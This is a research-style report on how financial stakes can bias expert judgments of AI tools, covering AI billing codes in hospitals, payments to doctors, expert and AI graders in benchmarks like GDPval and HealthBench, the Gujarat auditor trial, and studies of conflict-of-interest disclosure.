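Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusions as roughly flat in both groups, but in the fast-growing group they rose by about half, though from a very low level. The lack of transfusions is also weak evidence against any particular diagnosis, because even the other hospitals gave only about one transfusion for every seven anaemia codes. The fast growers may also have been missing real cases in 2022, when they recorded half as much anaemia as the other hospitals. Catching up would account for about half of their increase, but would not explain why they ended up so far above the others.

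An audit of one hospital system provides the strongest evidence of inflated bills. The system used the anaemia code for 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. An insurer had its own obstetrician review maternity cases there, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for anaemia. If those cases were typical, at most 4.7% of the 2024 admissions involved real anaemia, so the system may have billed slightly too little for anaemia before and far too much afterwards. However, this system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the reviewer worked for the insurer paying the bills.

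AI's role is harder to establish. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals in their data used AI, and inferred a connection from timing and press releases. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Luke Chalker of Blue Health Intelligence said that differences between hospitals were too large for ordinary explanations. He may be right, but a new coding policy or a consultant's advice could also produce a sudden jump. Federal inspectors found a sustained shift towards more expensive Medicare admissions between 2014 and 2019, when people did most of the coding.

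The anaemia codes also probably owe more to AI software that scans blood tests for billable diagnoses than to scribes, which listen to conversations and would find a low red-cell count less easily. Estimates that combine the two are therefore weak evidence of what scribes cost.

The estimated costs are large. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity. HFMA (2026), an association of health care finance staff, reports a broader estimate from Blue Health Intelligence of $2.3 billion over three years, at least $1.67 billion of it for outpatient care. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports an estimate of $942 million between 2023 and 2025, which the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published in September 2026. Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the association,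 accepted that there might be "an element of correct coding" in the rise but thought inflated coding was more likely.

### Insurers against hospitals

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated. It attributes higher coding intensity to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in the coding rules and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals, which leaves sicker patients behind. It adds that AI helps doctors code accurately and that people still check the results. Companies that sell billing software make a similar argument in LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026), presenting their tools as a correction for years of incomplete records.

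Each side interprets the evidence in a way that fits its financial interest. Insurers pay less if regulators and the public believe that hospitals inflate their bills, while hospitals and their software suppliers keep the revenue if the codes are correct. These interests are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but either could still be right.

The hospitals are right that the 2021 rules changed how doctors code and that simpler operations have moved to outpatient clinics. The association also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is based on the disputed diagnosis codes, so it would rise if either patients became sicker or hospitals coded more aggressively. An ageing population can hardly explain an eightfold increase in anaemia codes among new mothers at one hospital system in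 two years.

The association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. Private insurers that run Medicare plans receive more money for sicker members, and the fact sheet cites an official estimate that inflated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them. It also says some insurers automatically cut payments to hospitals without reading the records. Both charges, if true, show that insurers respond to incentives as hospitals do, but they are not evidence about whether a new mother had anaemia.

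In private, the two sides seem to disagree less. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) draws on a workshop of health systems, insurers, investors, software developers and federal officials that the institute held in January 2026. Caroline Pearson, who runs the institute, told Trang (2026), a reporter for STAT, that investors, insurers and providers had found it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". Pearson was relaying what others said, and told Axios that good data for 2025 did not yet exist. Still, agreement between people with opposing interests is more persuasive than a statement from either side alone. The agreement covers only the rise in coding intensity, and leaves open the harder question of whether the care justified the bills.

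Better evidence may come soon. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) are studying a health network that introduced a scribe in stages. Nearly every eligible doctor adopted it, so self-selection by enthusiasts should bias the results less than it did at UCSF. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health have announced a nationwide study of scribes and health spending. An audit could go further. Scribes can record visits, so independent coders could listen to a random sample and assign their own codes without knowing what the doctor had billed.

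None of this would show whether revenue changes doctors' opinions. UCSF researchers could investigate that, because they have surveyed doctors about their AI scribe and analysed billing records. If blinded reviewers found no difference in the notes' accuracy, but doctors whose revenue rose rated the notes as more accurate, the doctors' financial stake would be one possible explanation. That explanation would be more convincing if the pattern appeared only among doctors whose pay depends on what they bill.

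### Hospitals with shares in vendors

Some health systems have a second stake because they invest in the companies whose software they might recommend. Wennberg and colleagues report that Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles has invested in Fathom, which sells AI coding software, and that Mass General Brigham and Yale Medicine took part in a $55 million funding round for a competitor, CodaMetrix. A hospital with shares in a vendor gains if the software works well on its own wards, and gains again if good reports lead other hospitals to buy it. But it may have invested because its staff had tried the software and liked it, in which case the favourable opinion came before the stake.

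A hospital's interests may differ from its doctors'. Luann Racher, an obstetrician at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, told TechTarget that the goal of using a scribe there was "never to upcode, never to overcharge". A case study by SmarterDx, which sells different software that searches records for missed diagnoses, reports $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the same institution. Racher may be entirely right about the scribe, but doctors often have little to do with the billing office, so their statements are not enough to establish the institution's stake.

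### Payments to doctors

Companies also pay doctors directly. A 2025 research letter in JAMA put payments by makers of AI medical devices at $179 million. This total is little help in judging how much the payments influence doctors. Companies pay doctors for consulting, research, travel, meals and royalties on inventions, and a few inventors can account for a large share of the money. Many makers of AI devices also sell scanners or implants that use no AI, so a payment from one of them may have nothing to do with AI.

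Research on drugs gives some idea of how payments relate to doctors' judgements. DeJong and colleagues (2016) compared the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors with records of meals that drug companies bought them. Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it than doctors who received none. The odds were 18% higher for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and more than twice as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. The meals typically cost less than $20.

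The difference could mean that meals change doctors' minds, or that sales staff invite doctors who already like the drug. Any comparison between doctors who are paid by AI companies and doctors who aren't would have the same problem. Suppose 40 out of 100 doctors like an AI tool, and its maker hires ten of those 40 as advisers. All ten paid doctors endorse it, compared with 33% of the unpaid ones (30 of 90). The payments appear to triple the rate of endorsement, even though they haven't changed anyone's opinion.

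Researchers could better judge whether payments influence doctors' ratings by following the same doctors over time. Influence would be more plausible if doctors rated a tool higher after their first payment while similar unpaid doctors' ratings stayed the same. However, a company might have hired doctors whose opinion was already improving. Researchers could also check whether the paid doctors rated competing tools lower than before, since growing enthusiasm for AI in general should raise those ratings too.

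### Sponsorship and spin in research papers

Company money can also shape the published evidence that experts rely on when they judge a tool. In a 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device research, Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Sponsors may influence the design or the write-up, or they may fund trials of products that are likely to succeed. The review was not about AI, and AI studies may differ.

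Medical AI papers often claim more than their methods support, a practice researchers call spin. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. In 61, the abstract stated that the AI did at least as well as the doctors. Yet only nine of the studies collected their data prospectively, only six tested the AI in a real clinical setting, and the reviewers judged 58 to be at high risk of bias. The median study compared the AI with just four experts.

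Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in 152 studies of machine learning models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended using a model in everyday practice, 20 described models that nobody had tested on patients outside the original data. A doctor who read only the abstract could overrate such a model and recommend it in good faith.

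Both reviews cover papers now several years old, and neither shows that company money caused the spin. Academics without a sponsor also gain from striking results, which help them publish and win grants. To estimate what sponsorship adds, reviewers would need to check whether sponsored papers describe their results more favourably than independent papers about similar tools with similar results.

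## How stakes enter expert ratings used to evaluate AI models

The companies that build general-purpose AI models pay experts to grade the models' work. Customers, investors and regulators then use the scores to judge how close AI has come to matching professionals. A stake in the result can enter at every step, from the design of the test to the publication of the scores.

| Step | How a stake could enter | Evidence |
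|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer picks tasks or criteria that suit its models | Documented for Evolv's weapons scanner, only an opportunity in the evaluations below |
| Recruitment | Enthusiasts apply, or raters' employers have bought AI tools | Opportunity |
| Payment | Raters on a flat fee gain by letting an AI do the work | AI use measured among online workers, not experts |
| Rating | Raters recognise whose work they are judging | Clues documented, effect unknown |
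| Automation | The evaluator saves money by replacing experts with an AI grader | Much higher scores in one small exam, mixed results elsewhere |
| Publication | Whoever pays decides what appears | Documented for Evolv's scanner, only an opportunity below |

None of these evaluations varied what an expert rater stood to gain, so none shows that having a stake changes how experts rate AI models. The best evidence of distorted scores concerns AI graders, which have nothing to gain, although the people who decide to use them do.

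### Who the raters are

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better documented expert-rating pipelines. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own work, along with the finished results. Other professionals then compared AI models' attempts at 220 of these tasks with the human versions.

The people who supplied tasks needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Patwardhan and colleagues give less detail about the additional professionals who graded the results.

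Everyone involved had chosen to do paid work for an AI company. They may have liked AI more than their colleagues did, and they may have wanted more work from OpenAI. But they were also judging software that could one day do their jobs. The paper does not show which of these mattered more, or whether either affected the ratings.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the experts as "well compensated" but give no rate. In describing recruitment, they do not mention asking experts about shareholdings, consulting work or the AI tools their employers had bought. The experts' past employers include Google, whose Gemini model was among those tested. A former employee might still own Google shares, though a small holding would give them little reason to favor Gemini's work.

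An employer's purchases could matter more. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), outside vendors recruited and vetted 49 experts who helped write the scoring criteria. Their past or present employers include Amazon, which sells AI models, and Kaiser Permanente, which has given an AI scribe to thousands of its doctors. The experts could have come to share their employers' enthusiasm for AI, as the salaried agents in the company valuation experiment came to share their clients' views. That could have influenced the criteria for every model, though there is no evidence that this happened.

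Some newer evaluations report a narrower kind of independence. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) used three evaluators who were not authors, members of the authors' laboratory or members of a collaborating team. *EvoCowork* (October 2026), a test of AI on office tasks, used raters who had neither adapted the sampled tasks nor built the automated judges that graded them. These rules stop people from grading their own work, but they would still allow a rater whose employer sells a competing product.

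*InsClaimBench* (2026), also from October, gives more detail about pay. It reports paying four insurance claims experts the equivalent of 35 days of their regular pay to check a sample of the test's reference answers. This at least shows that the experts had little financial reason to rush.

### Recognising the source

GDPval's graders saw unlabelled work, and OpenAI removed the models' names from the files. But OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have guessed the source. If they did, a liking for one company or a dislike of AI in general could have affected their ratings.

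Nothing in the ranking suggests that graders favoured OpenAI, which paid them. Claude Opus 4.1, made by its competitor Anthropic, came first, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons with the human version. But all AI companies benefit when models look nearly as good as professionals, so grades that are fair between companies could still overstate how good the models are.

Even a small bias of that kind would matter, because OpenAI used the ratings to estimate how much time AI could save. In one of its scenarios, a professional tries the AI once, checks the result and redoes the whole task if the AI's version is worse. The estimate then simplifies to:

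**share of time saved = AI's win rate − (time to run and check the AI ÷ time to do the task unaided)**

GPT-5 won 39% of the time. Running it and checking its output took about 114 minutes, or 28% of the 404 minutes a professional needed for the average task. Subtracting that 28% from the win rate gives a saving of 11%. Any bias in the win rate therefore changes the claimed saving by the same number of percentage points. If the graders' stakes had added ten points to a true win rate of 29%, the real saving would be only about 1%.

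The scenario is also pessimistic because professionals would often fix a flawed draft rather than start again, and other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". The 404 minutes is also an estimate by the people who supplied the tasks, although other experts reviewed it.

### What agreement between raters can show

Evaluators usually check their raters by measuring how often the raters agree with each other. OpenAI's HealthBench offers the most data. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It has 5,000 health conversations, each with physician-written criteria for a good answer. Physicians also graded a large set of AI answers against 34 general criteria, and OpenAI released those grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas,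 2026) analysed 60,896 of the grades, from 186 physicians.

The table compares HealthBench with GDPval, *InsClaimBench* and *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which researchers chose between research ideas written by AI.

| Evaluation | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Which piece of work was better | 71% |
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | Whether an answer met a criterion | 77.5% |
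| *InsClaimBench* | Four claims experts | Whether reference answers were right | 91% |
| *Ideation Arena* | 105 researchers | Which research idea was better | 57% |

The percentages come from slightly different measures, and some of the agreement is due to chance. Two GDPval graders choosing at random would agree half the time. In HealthBench, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The insurance experts' agreement is still high after correcting for chance (about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect), probably because claims have clearer rules than research ideas do.

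Neither high agreement nor a large panel rules out a bias that all the raters share. In *EvoCowork*, two raters judge each piece of work independently and a third settles any disagreement, which should catch individual mistakes but not a preference all three share.

The HealthBench grades limit how much *differences* between physicians' stakes can have mattered. Borgohain and Mariathas found that stable differences in leniency account for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, which puts a typical physician's pass rate about seven percentage points above or below the average. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI for language teaching, such differences accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation when experts rated the test's tasks and criteria. HealthBench's yes-or-no questions may leave graders less room to be generous or harsh.

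Physicians with a stake in AI can't have graded much more leniently overall than the rest, unless there were very few of them. But a physician who favoured one company's model and marked down another's could have an ordinary average. The released grades identify physicians only by anonymous codes, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. The codes alone aren't enough to test whether financial ties predicted the grades.

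A rater's stake probably has the most influence on borderline answers, like the ambiguous accounts that Moore and colleagues gave to auditors. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of the answers that nearly everyone passed, but on 38.5% of those that fewer than half passed. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, so bias may affect ratings more when the test question is vague than when the medicine is uncertain.

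### Raters who let an AI do the rating

A rater who earns a flat $100 for a comparison that takes 100 minutes makes $60 an hour. If the rater instead asks a chatbot for the verdict and submits it after ten minutes, the hourly rate rises to $600. The rater has no stake in whether the AI under test does well, but this shortcut may still change the rating.

Suppose experts prefer the AI's work to a professional's 40% of the time, while a chatbot picks it 80% of the time. If raters secretly use the chatbot for 30% of the ratings, the AI's win rate rises to 52%, and the evaluator wrongly reports that the AI does better work than professionals. Agreement between raters, the usual check on rating quality, could even rise, since two raters who ask the same chatbot will often give the same answer.

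The available figures on how often paid workers use AI to do their tasks come from online workers who were writing rather than rating. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) cite an estimate that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summarising task on Prolific, a website for paid studies. In November 2024, they ran their own experiment, in which 208 Prolific workers wrote captions for photographs. Some workers learned that a graduate student would grade the captions, and others that ChatGPT would. Signs of outside help, mainly pasted text, appeared about 10% of the time with a human grader and 20% with ChatGPT.

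Both figures are too old to show how common the practice is in late 2026, and neither covers experts. Experts have reputations to protect, but AI is now far better at imitating an expert's reasoning, so using it is more tempting and harder to detect. The caption experiment also suggests that when an evaluator saves money by having an AI check the raters, more of them may use AI.

GDPval has some protection against rushed grading, because OpenAI's software recorded how long graders took. They averaged 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Most graders therefore seem to have spent real time on the work, although a few could have rushed without changing the average much.

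### Replacing experts with AI graders

GDPval needed nine expert comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. At more than an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours of professional time per model. AI grading costs far less. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 on AI grading for all their captions and $6,480 on three graduate students, who took an average of 54 hours each. AI graders also make very large studies practical. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 checked 3,474 of Google's AI-written health summaries against 41,180 of HealthBench's criteria, one at a time.

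An evaluator who judges an AI grader good enough is an expert endorsing a tool that cuts their own costs, so the hypothesis that experts overrate such tools applies to evaluators as much as to hospital executives.

A Polish exam shows how wrong such an endorsement could be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models take the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment and need 50 out of 100 points to pass, with up to 30 points given for using the right legal provisions. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

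| Judgment written by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, legal provisions | GPT-4o, legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. By the committee's standard, GPT-4o scored the best judgment 51 points too high and the worst 77 points too high, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct its grading. It gave a weak judgment nearly the same score as one that the committee considered fit for disqualification.

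The committee's marks may not be neutral either. Its members knew that an AI had written the judgments, because the law prevented the researchers from disclosing the exam questions in time for a blinded test. Some members belong to the chamber and might not welcome an AI that could do their work. They maintained that this knowledge had not influenced them, and their marking gives that some support. They gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 points out of 10 for language, close to GPT-4o's 8, and one of their complaints was that a judgment cited a provision that does not exist. Even so, the study covers only three judgments, written by models that are now old and marked by an even older AI grader.

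Newer graders do better on narrower questions. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B judged whether answers met HealthBench's general criteria. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.698, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.672 among the physicians themselves. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues' AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another.

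Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed experts about how they judge AI-written news, turned the answers into detailed standards and adjusted AI graders until they matched the experts' labels. On neutrality, their graders scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus, much better than AI models without this preparation. The researchers argue that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", but most of the team works for Forum AI, which builds these graders, so they have a similar interest in their own result.

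A grader can agree closely with experts on a list of criteria and still miss mistakes the list doesn't cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error at a time into otherwise unchanged AI answers. In 80% of their reviews, clinicians who checked a sample thought the error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet AI graders often gave the altered answer the same score when using the physician-written criteria from HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' questions. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score.

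Scores can miss errors partly because physicians wrote the criteria before seeing the answers' errors, and no list can anticipate every wrong dose or invented study. A physician applying the same criteria might give the same score, but could notice the dangerous dose and object. Farrow and colleagues found that criteria requiring a check of specific facts helped most. In a separate test that paired right and wrong answers, both answers got the same score in 3.6% of hard cases with those criteria and 39% without them.

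Scores also depend on which AI model does the grading. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular case but stricter on general criteria, so it does not compare its scores with published HealthBench results. Answer length can also sway AI graders, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted HealthBench Professional scores.

Developers have a further reason to like AI graders if they can use their own. GDPval's grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed less well with experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models than about other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that AI models tend to favour their own output, though lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. Although the grader offered a clear cost saving, they described its limits, marking 12 of the 220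 tasks as unsuitable for it and still recommending human experts.

### Evaluators who sell to developers

Outside evaluators can depend on developers for their income. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, raise this concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. Their main example is Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while publishing rankings that included both companies' models. Such a company could design its test around its clients' strengths. It could also favor clients by accident, if the experts who write a client's training data later grade the models and prefer answers that resemble their own.

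Bansal and Maini simulated the accidental version. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the experts at two rival companies, and each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' replies to about 800 new questions.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
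|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The choice of judge changed the result by almost 12 percentage points, enough to turn a near tie into a clear win. But the experiment can't show which judge was biased. Claude may have overrated the copy that imitated it, or GPT-4o may have underrated that copy. The simulation also involved no human experts and no money. It shows that AI models' preferences can carry over from training data to evaluation, which makes it plausible that people's preferences could too. Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

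Publication is the last point at which a stake can enter. The VHA's contracts stopped Reddy and colleagues from naming the weakest AI scribes, and Evolv cut unfavourable findings from a report on its own scanner. OpenAI employees ran GDPval and wrote it up, so they could have published only the most flattering figures. They reported that GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional, not counting the time to check its work, but also that it was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when checking and redoing were included. They also reported that GPT-5 did worse when the instructions left out some of the context.

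An evaluator can also keep the test private. Forum AI publishes its standards but withholds its questions so that developers can't train their models on them. But this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favour a client.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) explores this choice in a simulation of six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers, who react to one another over 40 rounds. In the simulation, keeping tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few.

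Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when developers pay them, but their experiment varies only whether the tests are public. It is therefore not evidence that developers capture evaluators, meaning that evaluators come to serve the companies they are supposed to judge. Even a simulation of capture could show only what follows from its assumptions. For example, if its designers guessed that evaluators add five points to a paying client's score, the simulation could show how far paying clients would rise in the rankings and whether they would attract more investment, but not whether evaluators actually add those points.

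## Ways to reduce or correct stake-driven bias in expert ratings

Long before AI, evaluators depended on the companies they judged. The strongest test of a remedy comes from pollution control in India, where researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid. Other remedies keep the stake but disclose it, balance it with an opposite stake, or estimate its effect and subtract it.

### The Gujarat audit trial

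Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who measures air and water pollutants on three visits and reports the results to the state regulator. Because the regulator can fine a factory, close it or cut off its electricity, an auditor who reports the truth may lose a client.

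Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their trial covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
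- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

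Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that many auditors did not take all the measurements.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of them were over the limit for particulates (solid particles in smoke), but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with nearly three quarters between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

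Auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

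Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so the improvement came at least partly from the changed incentives and not only from better auditors joining.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They have some evidence about the bonus, since reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one just as the bonus began. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have caused the rise. The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even with back-checks.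 Without back-checks, an auditor can accept higher pay and report no more accurately.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report for the trial's funder, describes a second experiment in which government inspectors visited plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this is because punishment was still several steps away. Frequent checks of expert raters might also achieve little if a bad result has no consequences.

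The trial mainly addressed dishonesty, though, and many experts who overrate an AI tool probably believe what they say. A bonus can persuade auditors to report a reading they already know, but it is less useful for people who don't know they are wrong, like the agents in the company valuation experiment, who stayed biased despite being offered money for accuracy. The same reforms may therefore affect doctors' ratings less than they affected pollution reports.

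### From pollution auditors to expert raters

Each part of the Gujarat reform has an equivalent for people who evaluate AI. The table also lists seeded items, which are test cases with known answers that the evaluator mixes in with the real work.

| Gujarat reform | Equivalent for expert ratings | Cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Someone other than the developer draws raters at random from a qualified pool | A larger pool, with some raters less suited to the task | No help if the whole pool has the same stake |
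| Fixed pay from a central pool | Raters earn the same whatever they conclude | A fee that covers careful work | Leaves outside stakes, such as an employer's savings |
| Back-checks | Other experts re-rate a random fifth of the work | About a fifth more rating time | The second rater may share the first one's bias |
| Bonus for accuracy | Raters earn more for matching back-checks or known answers | None, if average pay stays the same | Raters may guess what the checker thinks |
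| Not in the trial | Seeded items | Experts' time to write and verify them | Known answers exist only for some questions |

Back-checks are expensive when the work is slow. Re-rating a fifth of the comparisons in OpenAI's GDPval would take about 400 hours of professional time for each model. The results are also harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where the colleges used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors. GDPval's graders often disagreed with each other, so a single disagreement says little about either rater. An evaluator should look instead at whether a rater's disagreements lean in one direction. The Gujarat bonus relied on a score that can be adapted for this purpose:

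**lean = average of (rating − back-check) ÷ standard deviation of the back-checks**

If a doctor's ratings of an AI scribe average 0.4 points above the back-checks, and the back-checks have a standard deviation of 0.8, the doctor's lean is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. If this lean were common among doctors whose clinics would save money and rare among other doctors, that would suggest that the financial stake is biasing the ratings. But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a careless rater who is too high as often as too low could score zero.

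Test items with known errors can catch careless rating. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use, hidden in evaluators' routine work where possible. An evaluator could test the raters of an AI scribe by taking notes that several clinicians have verified and changing one drug dose in each. Farrow and colleagues similarly altered medical answers to test AI graders.

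A few planted errors are not enough to judge an individual rater. A good rater who catches 80% of them on average will still miss at least four out of ten about 12% of the time. It would be more reliable to pool the results of all the raters with a stake and compare them with the rest. But planted errors only test questions with known answers, where a stake probably matters least. A doctor who wants to keep a scribe may catch every wrong dose but still be generous about whether the notes are "well organised", which has no agreed answer.

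### Disclosure and its side effects

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, which is easy but doesn't remove the stake. In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure can also make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiments in detail.

In one experiment, 147 students worked as advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins after seeing it for ten seconds from about three feet away. The jars held $18.16 on average. The advisers had examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

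| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Estimators' average guess | Estimators' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led conflicted advisers to raise their advice by $4. The estimators seem to have trusted the advice less, but the gap between their guesses and the advice grew by only about $2.50. With disclosure, their average guess happened to be almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further from the true values.

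In the coin experiment, people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes helped them by accident. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four local houses, which averaged about $190,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. A later replication also found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no effect on recipients' estimates.

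Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or because they feel freer to do so after giving a warning (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that people may trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more obliged to follow it, because refusing would go against the adviser's interests.

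Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses two of their experiments. In Koch and Schmidt's, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect and listeners learned the right answers. In Church and Kuang's, it did so when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that the advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. Cain has an interest in defending his own earlier findings, but the objection applies well to ratings of AI, because nobody can prove that a doctor who gave an AI scribe 4 instead of 3.5 was lying.

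Disclosure can increase bias even among advisers who compete on reputation. In the experiments in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), such advisers showed little bias until the researchers introduced disclosure, and their advice then became biased in a way that was hard to detect. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can increase or reduce bias because it reminds advisers of the norms of their setting, which may be to put clients first or to look after themselves. This gives some reason to expect disclosure to work better with doctors than with salespeople.

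An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by asking raters to report their stakes privately, then using the individual answers to look for bias and publishing only totals, such as how many raters work for a customer of the developer. Raters would have less reason to exaggerate, because readers wouldn't see a warning next to any individual's rating. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

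### How much readers discount a conflicted result

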